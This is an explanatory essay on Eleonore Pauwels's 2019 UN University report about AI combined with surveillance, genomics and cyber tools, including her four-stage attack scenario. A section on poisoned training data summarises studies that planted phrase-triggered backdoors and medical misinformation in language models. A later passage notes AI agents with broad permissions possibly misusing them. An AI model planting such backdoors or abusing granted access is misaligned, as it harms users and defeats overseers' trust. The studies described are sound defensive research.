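# Eleonore Pauwels's 2019 UN University report on AI and converging risks

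## The UN setting and Pauwels's essays of 2018

*The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* is a 2019 report by the science-policy researcher Eleonore Pauwels for the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), a think tank within the UN. Pauwels argues that artificial intelligence (AI) becomes both more dangerous and more useful when people combine it with other technologies such as genomics, cyber tools and robotics. Because the UN has few means of anticipating what these combinations will do, she wants it to set up a body to study them in advance. According to Think UN's *The UN and Prevention in Era of AI* (2019), a blog summary with extracts from the report, she thinks AI could help prevent human trafficking, reduce civilian casualties and mediate conflicts.

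The UN Digital Library dates Pauwels's *The new geopolitics of converging risks* (2019), a 76-page report published in New York, to 29 April 2019, but United Nations University (2019) gives 3 January 2019 on its own page for the report. The April date is more likely because the blog summary followed in May. United Nations University's *Governance of AI* page also gives 3 January for another of the centre's reports, which suggests that the date is a default setting on the website.

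Pauwels came to AI from biotechnology. In 2006 and 2007 she worked in the Governance and Ethics Unit of the European Commission's research directorate, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' staff profile, *Eleonore Pauwels*. She then moved to the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a policy institute in Washington, where her early work compared European and American approaches to governing synthetic biology. She spent ten years in its science and technology programme and led its Anticipatory Intelligence Lab before her fellowship at UNU-CPR in 2018 and 2019, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Eleonore Pauwels*. She had worked on most of the report's subjects before she joined the UN. The publication list in the Wilson Center's *Eleonore Pauwels* includes a 2016 brief on how weak cybersecurity was hurting biotechnology and two from 2017 on AI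 and genomics.

### Dual use, convergence and foresight

A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Pauwels uses the term throughout, though she has reservations about it. In *The Ethical Anatomy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post she wrote in July on joining UNU-CPR, she took up an older argument that complex technologies are "dual-nature, not just dual-use". Designers build values and blind spots into a system before anyone decides how to use it. Her example was facial recognition software that fails to recognize the features of people with darker skin. Such software can do harm even when nobody misuses it, so rules against misuse would not be enough.

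AI convergence is Pauwels's term for the combination of AI with other technologies, so that each extends what the others can do. UNU-CPR's account of Pauwels's *The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* includes among these technologies biotechnology, cyber technology, robotics, additive manufacturing (3D printing) and affective computing, which is software that tries to detect, interpret or influence human emotions. In a biology laboratory, for example, gene editing and DNA synthesis change the organism, robots do the bench work, and cloud computing lets someone far away order the experiment. Dunlap and Pauwels (2017), in *The Intelligent and Connected Bio-Labs of the Future*, pointed out that researchers could already run a growing number of tasks remotely "with a few clicks of the mouse". Convergence therefore changes who can do the research as well as how fast it goes. Arms-control specialists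 were working on the same problem, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) drew on a briefing paper by Pauwels for *Bio Plus X* (2019), its study of biotechnology and converging technologies.

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, often through scenarios, to guide decisions now rather than to predict what will happen. Pauwels usually writes "inclusive foresight", meaning that the countries that buy technology should take part alongside those that make it.

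### The prevention agenda and the technology strategy

The word "prevention" in the report's subtitle, *The UN and Prevention in the Era of AI*, refers to a programme of António Guterres, who became UN Secretary-General in January 2017. In his *Remarks to the Security Council Open Debate* (2017), his first formal appearance before the Council, Guterres called prevention "not merely a priority, but the priority". He complained that the UN and its members spent far more time and resources responding to crises than preventing them, perhaps because averted crises get no television coverage. He also said that states had missed chances to act because they mistrusted one another's motives and worried about sovereignty.

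In an article that October in the UN's magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2017), Guterres defined prevention as doing everything possible to help countries avert crises that cost many lives and undermine the institutions on which peace and development depend. He planned to pursue it through development, partnerships, UN reform and more diplomacy. Member states would keep the main responsibility. The "integrated prevention platform" he promised would be a way of thinking and acting, "not a new entity or structure".

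Neither text lists technology among the causes of crisis. Guterres cited inequality, weak institutions, competition for resources and sectarian division, and said that climate change, population growth, crime and terrorism made them all worse. According to the Global Observatory, an online magazine of the International Peace Institute in New York, he added technology to the UN's priorities in January 2018. In July he appointed a High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation under Jack Ma and Melinda Gates, and in September he issued the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018).

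This was the first internal strategy on the subject for the whole UN system. Guterres committed the organisation to training its staff, consulting more widely, supporting talks on norms and helping governments to build their own expertise. He kept the strategy's ambitions small, describing work on technology as part of existing mandates, "not a new mandate", and admitted that many people in industry did not see the UN as an obvious partner. Shortly before the strategy's release, two outside specialists, Muggah and Kavanagh, wrote in *6 ways to ensure AI and new tech works* that it would "not fundamentally change the game", since member states had limited appetite for major new agendas.

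UNU-CPR had a small part in the strategy. The centre took its current form in New York in July 2018, when the university merged its office there with policy experts from Tokyo. The centre's own *UNU-CPR Strategy 2019-2021* describes close working relations with the Secretary-General's office. According to United Nations University's *About UNU-CPR*, the centre is also academically independent under a charter that the General Assembly adopted in 1973. Its reports can therefore reach senior officials easily, but they are not UN policy and are not binding.

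On the last page of the strategy, Guterres asked his office to work with the university on a "digital participatory platform" to collect feedback on how the UN could better engage with outsiders and with new technologies. Cockayne and Pauwels (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, wrote that this mandate prompted the AI and Global Governance Platform, which the centre launched on 14 October 2018 and Pauwels led. The platform was considerably broader than the one Guterres had requested, and researchers, officials and company leaders would use it to publish on how to govern AI. According to United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Governance*, one of its three themes was mapping AI futures through scenarios, a method Pauwels would use in the report.

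### Four texts, August to December 2018

Pauwels developed the argument in public during her first months at the centre, beginning with a seminar on 22 June 2018. The seminar's programme survives as the International Peace Institute's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018). She spoke in a session on development and inequality, for which the organisers had already named the convergence of AI with biotechnology and large data sets as a major factor in which countries would gain and which would fall behind.

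The Global Observatory interviewed Pauwels on the sidelines and published the conversation in August as *Artificial Intelligence and the Work of the UN*. She focused on convergence, saying that AI in itself "is just a form of enhanced computation" and is interesting because of what it combines with. She hoped that AI could identify new diseases and epidemics from biological markers, but saw obvious risks in connecting the laboratories that would have to share the data. She also noted that the same methods can automate a hacking campaign or detect and stop one.

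David Li, founder of the Shenzhen Open Innovation Lab and the other guest in the interview, was sceptical of talk about controlling AI. People describe AI as though it were a nuclear bomb that someone could contain and supervise, he said, and then argue over who should manage it. He wanted cheap, open tools in the hands of the communities that need them. Pauwels agreed that the UN should move from top-down to bottom-up innovation. But if anyone can build the tools locally, an international body has much less to supervise, and in her later texts she does not fully settle how local innovation and international oversight fit together.

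In October, Pauwels turned to power between states in *The new geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, a short World Economic Forum article on three challenges for the UN. The first is that AI is dual-use, and her example is the deepfake, a synthetic video or recording that impersonates a real person. The second is that AI is converging with biotechnology and with data on behaviour. The third, which was new, is a "cyber race" in which strong states and large technology platforms compete for the world's data. This race leads to "cyber-colonization", where a state uses AI and biotechnology to understand and perhaps control another country's population and ecosystems. Pauwels called this increasingly likely but gave no case of it, so it is a forecast. In this article she also openly doubted, for the first time, whether the UN could do much. She called the obstacle "trust-deficit disorder",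 a phrase Guterres had used in his *Address to the General Assembly* (2018) a few weeks before.

The third text, UN News' *Artificial Intelligence raises ethical, policy challenges*, is an interview from mid-November. In it, Pauwels described an "Internet of Bodies", in which wearable sensors, implants, brain-computer interfaces and portable DNA sequencers send data about people to networks where AI can analyse it. She asked who would own this data, and warned of a conflict of interest because the companies that profit from it are often also responsible for protecting it.

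Little of this was new, and much of the wording, including the point about conflicting interests, had appeared that spring in *Searching for Privacy in the Internet of Bodies*, an essay Pauwels wrote with Denton, a Wilson Center colleague. The essay called for an international network of technologists, ethicists, policymakers, writers and artists to agree on norms, but by November Pauwels wanted the UN to help build such networks, with foresight as their main task.

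On 3 December Pauwels presented her argument at a seminar for conflict-prevention officials in the Policy and Mediation Division of the UN Department of Political Affairs. She spoke about forged videos, attacks on supply chains and the hacking of AI systems to mount attacks with pathogens or toxins (United Nations, 2018).

Pauwels published her fullest statement of the year on 21 December, in an essay in the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018). She reused much of the October article, along with several examples of surveillance, but now tied the whole argument to Guterres's agenda. She wrote that AI's role "will be crucial in the prevention agenda". Her examples of how AI could help included the Famine Action Mechanism, a World Bank project with the UN and other partners that would use machine learning to detect when a food crisis was about to become a famine and would link the warning directly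 to funding. The Bank was still building it, so the example illustrated how AI might be used for prevention but could not yet show that the approach worked.

### Why the UN is poorly placed

The December essay also gives her clearest account of the UN's weakness. The organisation works "at the inter-State level", through agreements among governments, but the technologies she describes are increasingly decentralised and beyond any state's control. Private companies own almost all the relevant data and understand the algorithms better than UN officials do, which limits how well the UN can monitor human rights. Responsibility for what a system does is spread among developers, users and hackers, which she calls "atomized responsibility". Most of them are not governments, so treaties do not bind them directly.

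History gives the diagnosis some support. Another article in the same issue (United Nations, 2018) compared AI with atomic energy and crewed spaceflight. Governments developed those earlier technologies themselves, whereas private companies set the pace of AI. Policy kept up better with the earlier technologies. States approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956 and concluded the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.

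Her account is less consistent about who holds power. In July she wrote that only about 0.004% of the world's population had the knowledge and power to build such systems, and her examples of surveillance and cyber-colonisation feature strong states and very large firms. In December she stressed how many actors could get hold of the technology. Both can be true if few people build advanced systems and many can use them, but the remedies differ. The UN would have to win over a handful of governments and companies to address concentrated power, and reach thousands of small users it has never dealt with to address dispersed power.

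Pauwels doubted that even the handful would cooperate. Companies, she wrote, may see little value in multilateral approaches to "lucrative and proprietary technologies". Powerful states may prefer to lock in their advantages and write their own rules, and may resist UN involvement, especially in military uses. She also saw nationalist politics limiting what the UN could do.

She answered that the UN should act as a broker between companies, the countries that make the technology ("tech-leaders") and the countries that receive it ("tech-takers"). Its tasks would be foresight, negotiating norms, and monitoring with common standards and oversight. Her own objection still applies, because a government that resists UN involvement can refuse both norms and oversight. Companies may be easier to bring in. Muggah and Kavanagh found them wary of UN bureaucracy but keen to engage with the UN, because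 they feared that powerful states would otherwise shut them out or hold them to ransom. Foresight requires the least cooperation from unwilling states, because a team can study a risk without anyone first agreeing to limits.

The threats in the essays are single episodes, such as a forged video on the eve of an election. Pauwels does not follow any of them step by step to show which technologies combine and where someone could have intervened, so she wrote scenarios for the report to do this. She also gives the three tasks to "an array of entities" within the UN system without saying which. To fill that gap, she proposed in the report a Global Foresight Observatory, which a team inside the UN would convene. Guterres had promised prevention without a new entity and technology work without a new mandate, which left little room for a large new agency.

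## How the report says AI combines with surveillance, genomics and cyber tools

Most of Pauwels's argument depends on what happens when people combine AI with surveillance, genomics and cyber tools. Cameras, DNA sequencers and computer networks supply data or give someone access to it. AI finds patterns in that data, makes predictions from it or forges more of it. Pauwels gives her main examples in the December 2018 essay for the United Nations and in *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli* (2019), a World Economic Forum article she wrote to present the report.

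### One profile from many records

Cameras produce far more footage than anyone can watch, but facial recognition lets the police search it for one face and trace that person's movements across many cameras. A DNA record can also lead to relatives who never gave a sample. Pauwels told UN News that such records were entering "increasingly interconnected databases of faces, genomes, biometrics, and behaviors". Someone with access to all of them could start from a face in a crowd and find a name, a family, a medical history and a daily routine. Affective computing would add an estimate of what the person feels. Pauwels fears control as well as the loss of privacy, because whoever can predict how people behave can also nudge them.

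Some of her examples of this are better supported than others. The best documented concerns 5,000 school students whose photographs and saliva went into a database of faces and genomes without their informed consent. Her source was a December 2017 *Wall Street Journal* report on China's DNA database.

Pauwels also wrote that governments were building databases to connect faces, genomes and financial records to "credit ratings, jobs and the loyalty rankings of citizens". She cited no source for the loyalty rankings and did not name the country, though the surrounding examples are Chinese. She probably had in mind China's social credit programme. In 2018 it consisted of blacklists, such as one for people who ignored court judgments, and local trials, some of which scored residents. No national score ranked every citizen, so her claim describes at most what some officials hoped to build.

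In a third example, from the United States, Pauwels wrote that emotional analysis was "already being used in the courtroom" to detect remorse in videos of depositions, statements that lawyers record before a trial. Her source was a customer story on the website of Affectiva, a company that sells emotion-reading software. The story is evidence that a firm had a product and a client, but it does not show that any judge or jury relied on the results, or that the software can recognise remorse.

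### Affective computing and its critics

Psychological research bears on whether such software can work at all. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and named Affectiva among the companies that claimed to read emotions from faces. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people also scowl when confused or concentrating, and an angry person may smile, laugh or keep still.

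Barrett and colleagues drew three objections from this. People do not express a given emotion through the same facial movements consistently enough for an observer to rely on them. No facial movement is specific to one emotion. Researchers have not studied enough cultures and situations to know how far their results apply elsewhere. Psychologists of the "basic emotion" school would reply that each emotion still has a core expression, which manners, self-control and culture modify. Even if they are right, the software can analyze only the modified expression.

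A later study, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021), supports this. Researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Barrett also worked on this study, so it is not independent confirmation.

These findings change the risk more than they remove it. Pauwels wrote that algorithms can "successfully analyse us", and feared that software would reveal too much about people. Software that is often wrong can do as much damage if employers or courts believe it. Barrett and colleagues warned that a defendant whose feelings are misjudged can lose their children, their freedom or their life. They raised the same objection to software for job interviews, another of Pauwels's examples. According to the Association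 for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), they accepted that a program might detect how an applicant's face moves, but not what the movement means. Their review leaves open whether software could do better by combining faces with heart rate, speech and behaviour, which is closer to what Pauwels describes.

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU AI Act's grounds for the ban include limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues had named. The ban covers job interviews, because the European Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace, but it does not cover deposition videos.

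### Using the same data for prevention

Pauwels expects large benefits from the same methods. In the December essay she pointed to research on software that tracks students' wellbeing through their phones and movements, and on tutoring programs that respond to a learner's mood. For the UN, forecasting is the more important use. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were developing the machine-learning systems for the World Bank's Famine Action Mechanism. Such forecasts rely more on data about districts and harvests than on data about named people, so they can help without combining anyone's data into a personal profile.

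AI is harder to apply to conflict, though Pauwels expects it, together with human and political expertise, to help mediate, combat hate speech, and investigate forgeries and election fraud. The nearest working example in her essay is a project by UN Global Pulse, the UN's data-innovation initiative, that used machine learning to measure how extremist violence affects hateful speech online. A mediator could use such a tool to detect rising tension, but it could not negotiate, and Pauwels names no system that does.

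Forecasting violence may also require the surveillance that Pauwels warns against. In a later policy brief, the Global Center, a security-policy organisation, said that conflict-prevention efforts "may gradually rely on new, enhanced forms of behavioral surveillance", using technology from private companies in weakly regulated supply chains. A UN office seeking early warning of riots would then depend on records that a government could use to find protest organisers.

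### Genomics and laboratories run by software

Sequencing machines turn an organism's DNA into a long text. Researchers use machine learning to compare many such texts with medical records and find which variations are associated with which diseases. Doctors can use the results to estimate who is at risk, and researchers can use them to decide which genes to study or edit. Pauwels's examples include blood tests for several cancers.

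SIPRI's *Bio Plus X*, published in March 2019, a month before Pauwels's report, covered similar ground and gave more detail on epidemics. Scientists had used a portable sequencing laboratory to follow the evolution of Ebola in Guinea and Zika in Brazil. Software could combine such results with data on climate, travel and farming to predict where a disease will spread. A group at Carnegie Mellon University had written a program that scans social media for mentions of new symptoms. AI might also help investigators decide whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate, but an expert whom SIPRI consulted doubted that the UN Security Council would accept a conclusion that nobody could explain.

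In a 2017 brief that SIPRI quoted, Pauwels and Vidyarthi found "still pervasive uncertainty" about how well machine learning would draw useful conclusions from different kinds of biological data.

Automation then connects the analysis to physical work in cloud labs, the remotely operated robotic laboratories that Dunlap and Pauwels described in 2017. Robots can work day and night, and other scientists can repeat their procedures more exactly. Emerald, an American provider, offered more than 60 kinds of task. Cloud labs give people without their own laboratory access to advanced equipment, which is both a benefit and a worry. Because the instructions are now data, an intruder could change them, and Pauwels fears that this could contaminate medicines.

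SIPRI agreed with Pauwels that these combinations could make biological weapons easier to develop, but judged the danger more cautiously. It thought a weapon that harmed only people with particular genes "may not represent an urgent or major risk", because making one would require so much money and expertise that most attackers would choose a gun or ordinary poison. The need for practical skill remained a barrier to making any biological weapon, and cloud labs required customers to have a formal link with a company or university, so nobody could use them completely anonymously. SIPRI relied partly on Pauwels's earlier papers for its discussion of cloud labs and the theft of genetic data, so the two publications are not independent evidence on those points.

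Pauwels and SIPRI differ more in how they would address the problem. SIPRI starts from the law. The 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention bans states from developing or holding biological agents that have no peaceful justification, whatever tools are used to make them, so a weapon made in a cloud lab is already illegal. But states lack a way to monitor the tools. Export controls work best on physical goods that pass through customs, while designs and software cross borders as files. Private companies do most of the development, and the technology changes too quickly for a fixed technical definition to last. SIPRI also observes that the bodies responsible for the various treaties are much less connected than the technologies. It recommends changes to existing institutions, including a scientific advisory board for the convention, while Pauwels wants a new network to study AI convergence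 across all fields. Her approach covers more, including surveillance and disinformation, but SIPRI's has the advantage of building on rules that states have already accepted.

### Cyber tools and data-poisoning

Besides automating or stopping a hacking campaign, AI can help an intruder change data without anyone noticing. Pauwels calls this data-poisoning, which she defines in her article for the World Economic Forum as manipulating data to deceive. Her first example is an experiment on hospital scans.

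In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a generative adversarial network to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them. In such a network, one program makes forgeries while another learns to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. The researchers hired three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to examine 100 scans each, 70 of which were forgeries.

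The radiologists read the first 80 scans without knowing that some were altered. They found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with an added tumour, and declared the patient free of cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They made one mistake in 60 readings of genuine scans. Mirsky and colleagues wrote that the forgeries also completely fooled a prizewinning AI model for detecting lung cancer, but their own counts show that it caught 4 of the 30 removals.

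The researchers explained the attack to the radiologists before the last 20 scans. The radiologists were still fooled by 60% to 70% of the added cancers and about 90% of the removals (the paper gives slightly different figures in different places). They also mistook some real tumours for fakes.

The researchers compared the AI network with a simpler automatic method, which pasted images of real tumours into ten healthy scans. They mixed these forgeries with ten genuine cancer scans. One of the radiologists identified every forgery but also rejected three of the genuine scans. The simpler method left visible seams, whereas the AI network fitted its tumours to the surrounding tissue.

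In a covert test at a working hospital, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered scans because the internal network did not encrypt them. The supplier of the hospital's software, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told the researchers that encryption was "not common practice". Hospitals could prevent much of the danger by encrypting their networks and having scanners digitally sign each image, which the standard file format already allowed.

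Pauwels went somewhat further than this evidence. She wrote that the images had deceived "even the most skilled doctors" and that healthy people could receive chemotherapy. The experiment tested three fairly junior radiologists on one disease, and nobody received treatment. The radiologists thought about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and a biopsy would usually show no tumour. Removing a real cancer from a scan is probably more dangerous than adding a fake one, because a doctor who sees a clean scan has no reason to order another test.

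Machine-learning researchers use "data-poisoning" to mean corrupting the data a model learns from. Mirsky and colleagues changed the patient's scans and left the hospital's diagnostic tools alone, so their experiment does not fit that technical sense. Pauwels's wider definition covers it, along with forged videos and altered instructions for a 3D printer, which SIPRI noted can produce parts with hidden faults. Her definition shows how many institutions depend on data they cannot easily check, but it groups together problems that need different defences. A digital signature can protect a scan on its way to the doctor, but it does not help if a model has learned from false information published on the web.

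### Poisoned training data

Researchers have since learned much more about poisoning in the narrow sense. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues took The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models, and replaced 0.001% of its tokens (words and word fragments) with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text repeated medical errors more often than clean models but scored as well on the usual medical tests, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would not notice the difference.

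The effect was modest, with harmful answers increasing by 4.8%, according to the 2025 review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Alber and colleagues also built a defence that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, though about one in five of its alarms was false.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's size affects the difficulty of poisoning it. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour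 that appears only when the user's text contains a particular phrase. In this study, the phrase made the model write gibberish.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers trained finished models further, this time to make them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. A larger training set therefore protects a model less than people had thought, and it gives an attacker more places to hide the documents.

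But gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and the largest of these models was small compared with the leading commercial ones. In a related test, the phrase made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The figure of 250 documents also does not apply to the medical case, because Alber and colleagues wanted a model that made more errors in general, without any secret phrase.

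Both results support Pauwels's view that a small change to data can do harm that ordinary checks miss. They lend less support to her prediction that data-poisoning "may soon infect country-wide genomics databases". Developers collect much of their training text from the open web, where anyone can publish, but an attacker would normally have to break into a national genomics database or bribe someone inside to corrupt it.

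### Cyber-colonization and the Global South

Pauwels expects AI convergence to create inequality between countries as well as new weaknesses within them. She predicts that states in the Global South will be the first targets of virtual conflict and "cyber-colonization".

Her first reason is old and poorly defended computer systems. A state that cannot prevent or repair attacks on its data may attract mercenary hackers and terrorist groups, who can use it as a base against others, which endangers the whole region. Poorer states are also more exposed to what she calls data-predation, in which outsiders take a population's data and earn the profits elsewhere. In the December essay she described knowledge of other countries' populations and ecosystems as "bio-intelligence", a strategic advantage that strong states would want for medicine and military research. The most exposed states also have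 the least influence over the rules, because they lack the money, specialists and foresight tools to shape them.

In the World Economic Forum article, Pauwels cited hate speech against the Rohingya on Facebook in Myanmar, and 2018 rumours of child abduction in India that led to more than 30 deaths. These cases show how deadly false stories can be where institutions are weak or slow to respond. They do not quite match the prediction, because she identified no foreign power behind them and did not claim that AI had produced the messages.

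Richer countries have weak security too. Mirsky and colleagues easily found 1,849 medical-image servers exposed to the internet, and the supplier that saw no need for encryption sold its software worldwide. A saboteur also has less to corrupt in a country with few automated laboratories and no national genomics database. Pauwels wrote that every country is a potential target.

Pauwels's argument is more convincing about data extraction than about sabotage. A government that buys DNA sequencing, data storage and analysis from foreign companies may have to hand over its citizens' data to use those services, so no one needs to break into its systems to get the data. The help she proposes for poorer states therefore includes fairer exchanges of data and technology as well as better security.

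## The scenario of a combined attack and how it looks in 2026

In most of her examples, Pauwels treats forged scans, stolen genetic data and deadly rumours as separate dangers. According to UNU-CPR's account of the report, she also developed scenarios of both opportunities and risks. In her World Economic Forum article introducing the report, she described an attack that combines several of these dangers.

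### Four stages

The attack starts with malicious software that contaminates medicines by corrupting the instructions in automated drug production. This applies the data poisoning of the CT-scan experiment to a factory. The attackers then misuse a cloud lab to produce a harmful organism, and release it. Finally, they flood social media with warnings about contaminated medicine to frighten the people already affected.

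Pauwels calls the last stage "false narratives", but in her scenario the warnings would be partly true, because the attackers have contaminated some medicines. A health ministry could not simply deny them. It would have to tell people which batches were safe, and the production records it needed for this might be corrupt too. An attack on data can therefore make it harder for a government to respond to the panic that follows.

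### Why Pauwels puts trust first

Pauwels expects such an attack to kill people and cost a great deal of money, but writes that "the most damaging impact would be on citizens' trust". She means trust in governments, emergency data systems, laboratories, food supplies and hospitals. She does not defend this ranking at length, but the scenario suggests a reason. Ending an outbreak depends on people taking medicine, going to hospital and believing official advice. Patients who have learned that medicines and records can be falsified may refuse treatment long after the manufacturer has replaced a contaminated batch.

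In the extracts that Think UN published, she also warns of a slower loss of trust in society that requires no attack, among people who fear becoming useless in a changing economy and have no say in innovation. She wants governments to build a new social contract and invest in social cohesion, so that communities can recover from shocks. This argument is connected to her attack scenario, since rumours about medicine would probably spread more easily where people already distrusted the authorities.

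The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, also discusses trust in *Converging Risks* (May 2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 people. The federation worries more about disinformation gradually eroding trust than about any single forgery. It adds that states may suspect an enemy of poisoning their data even when nobody has. But it calls the effects of disinformation diffuse and hard to measure, which makes it difficult to show that lost trust would be worse than the deaths.

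Pauwels's ranking of lost trust as the worst result is plausible for an outbreak that doctors quickly contain, but much harder to defend for a pandemic that kills millions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, ran an exercise on such a pandemic at the Munich Security Conference. Its *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* describes how, in the exercise, a fictional extremist group used AI tools to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people.

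### How likely is the whole attack?

Pauwels calls her scenario "likely" but gives no probability and no period of time. An illustration with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that attackers attempt all four stages, that each has a one in two chance of success, and that no stage affects another. The chance that all four succeed is

(1/2) × (1/2) × (1/2) × (1/2) = 1/16, or about 6%.

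The complete attack is much less likely to succeed than any single stage, but the chance that all four stages fail is also 1/16, so at least one succeeds 15 times out of 16.

The stages of a real attack would not be independent. Attackers who fail in the laboratory have nothing to release, which lowers the chance of at least one success to 7/8. The attackers' skill and the chance of detection matter more. A group able to corrupt a drug factory's data would probably be better than average at the other stages. If each later stage had a four in five chance once the previous one had succeeded, the whole attack would succeed about 26% of the time. If the first intrusion instead alerted the defenders and cut each later chance to one in five, the figure would be 0.4%. These figures all assume that a capable group decides to try.

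Security planners often calculate risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. The Federation of American Scientists similarly warns that this formula is only a rough guide, because attackers adapt to defences and the three factors affect one another.

A single stage of the scenario can do great harm. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread automatically far beyond its original target and caused damage that the federation puts at over $10 billion. The drugmaker Merck told investors that the attack had disrupted its manufacturing and research. NotPetya made data unusable instead of subtly changing it, and it involved no organism. But it did disrupt drug production, which makes the first stage of the scenario easier to believe than the complete sequence.

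*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* has since estimated one part of the danger, finding that AI might raise the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, reached similar middle estimates, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain. The estimate does not cover corrupted drug production or a disinformation campaign. But because it is a number, readers can dispute its assumptions and revise it, which they could not do if the danger were only described as "likely".

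### Scenarios as evidence

People who write scenarios usually reply that they are not forecasting. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five futures, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can look for policies that would work in all of them. The Federation of American Scientists likewise treats its worst cases as "analytically useful stress tests" and does not try to determine how probable they are.

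As a stress test, Pauwels's scenario exposes a real weakness. She points out that most of the fields involved "are governed in silos". In a typical country, a medicines regulator would investigate the contaminated drugs, a cybersecurity agency would look into the intrusion, a public health agency would trace the outbreak, and the police or a media regulator would deal with the messages. Each could do its job well without noticing that the same group was behind all four events.

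Africa offers a current example of such a gap. Its institutions have mostly governed AI and biotechnology separately, according to *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention certifies people in physical containment and laboratory safety, but has no certified training in auditing biological design software. An inspector trained only in physical safety could miss a digital intrusion, whatever the probability of the attack Pauwels describes.

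A vivid scenario can also mislead. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts, though it can never be. A reader of Pauwels's article could easily conclude that the four-stage attack is more likely than simple sabotage of a drug factory. By calling the attack "likely", Pauwels encouraged that mistake and weakened the defence that scenarios are not predictions.

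NTI concluded that the scenario in its Munich exercise was a plausible near-term risk. The judgement of specialists is some evidence for that, but the organisers chose the death toll when they wrote the scenario, so the toll is not evidence of what a real attack would do.

More formal methods also depend heavily on judgement. In a 2020 article in *Health Security*, John O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson examined three existing frameworks for assessing risk and applied them to the convergence of AI and biotechnology. They argued that specialists are unlikely to understand the combined risks by studying either field alone, and that uncertainties multiply as technologies merge. Experts using such frameworks generally estimate how easily someone could misuse a technology and how bad the results would be. They can draw on past accidents and attacks when the technology is established, but a new combination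 has almost no record, so their estimates are largely guesswork, even when carefully combined into a score.

Later reviewers found similar problems. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* notes that frameworks vary widely in the risks and consequences they cover, and that experts in AI algorithms or biological data do not always contribute to them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) examined whether researchers had a clear account of how AI would increase the danger and a sound way to test it, and concluded that the studies were at an early stage and often speculative or weak in method.

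The US National Academies have recommended an "if–then" strategy, which depends less on guessing probabilities. Officials decide in advance which observable developments should prompt an evaluation. *From capability uplift to capability governance* applies this strategy to AI systems that can turn a biological goal into a series of laboratory tasks. Evaluators would check whether such a system only suggests ideas or can also send jobs to a cloud lab. If it can, the safeguards would include human approval before it acts and logs that reveal any tampering. These measures address the second stage of Pauwels's scenario without requiring anyone to decide how likely the other three are. Officials must still know which developments to look for, and a scenario can help them draw up the list.

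### The first stage: corrupted data

The Federation of American Scientists says sophisticated cyber operations now take less skill than they used to, which would make the first stage easier to attempt. The federation also treats corrupted data as a serious weakness, though most of its examples are military. An attacker can alter data before it enters a system, and the change is often hard to detect when the data comes from outside suppliers. After a failure, investigators may find it extremely hard to tell which source caused the error. A drug factory that used outside data could face the same problem.

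Pauwels imagines human hackers using AI as a tool. Her article does not consider that AI systems could themselves become a threat, but the federation takes that possibility seriously. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps, and the federation compares one with broad permissions to an employee who misuses a trusted position. It also reports that researchers disagree about the evidence, much of which comes from artificial tests. A defender would have to repair corrupted data whether a person or an agent had caused the damage.

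### The laboratory and the outbreak

The Federation of American Scientists judges that AI can meaningfully reduce the shortage of information that once held back biological attackers, but that significant barriers remain in laboratory work, in the know-how that comes from experience, and in obtaining materials. It also warns that a high score on virology questions does not necessarily mean a model could help someone do harmful work. This assessment is close to what SIPRI concluded in 2019, although the information barrier is now lower.

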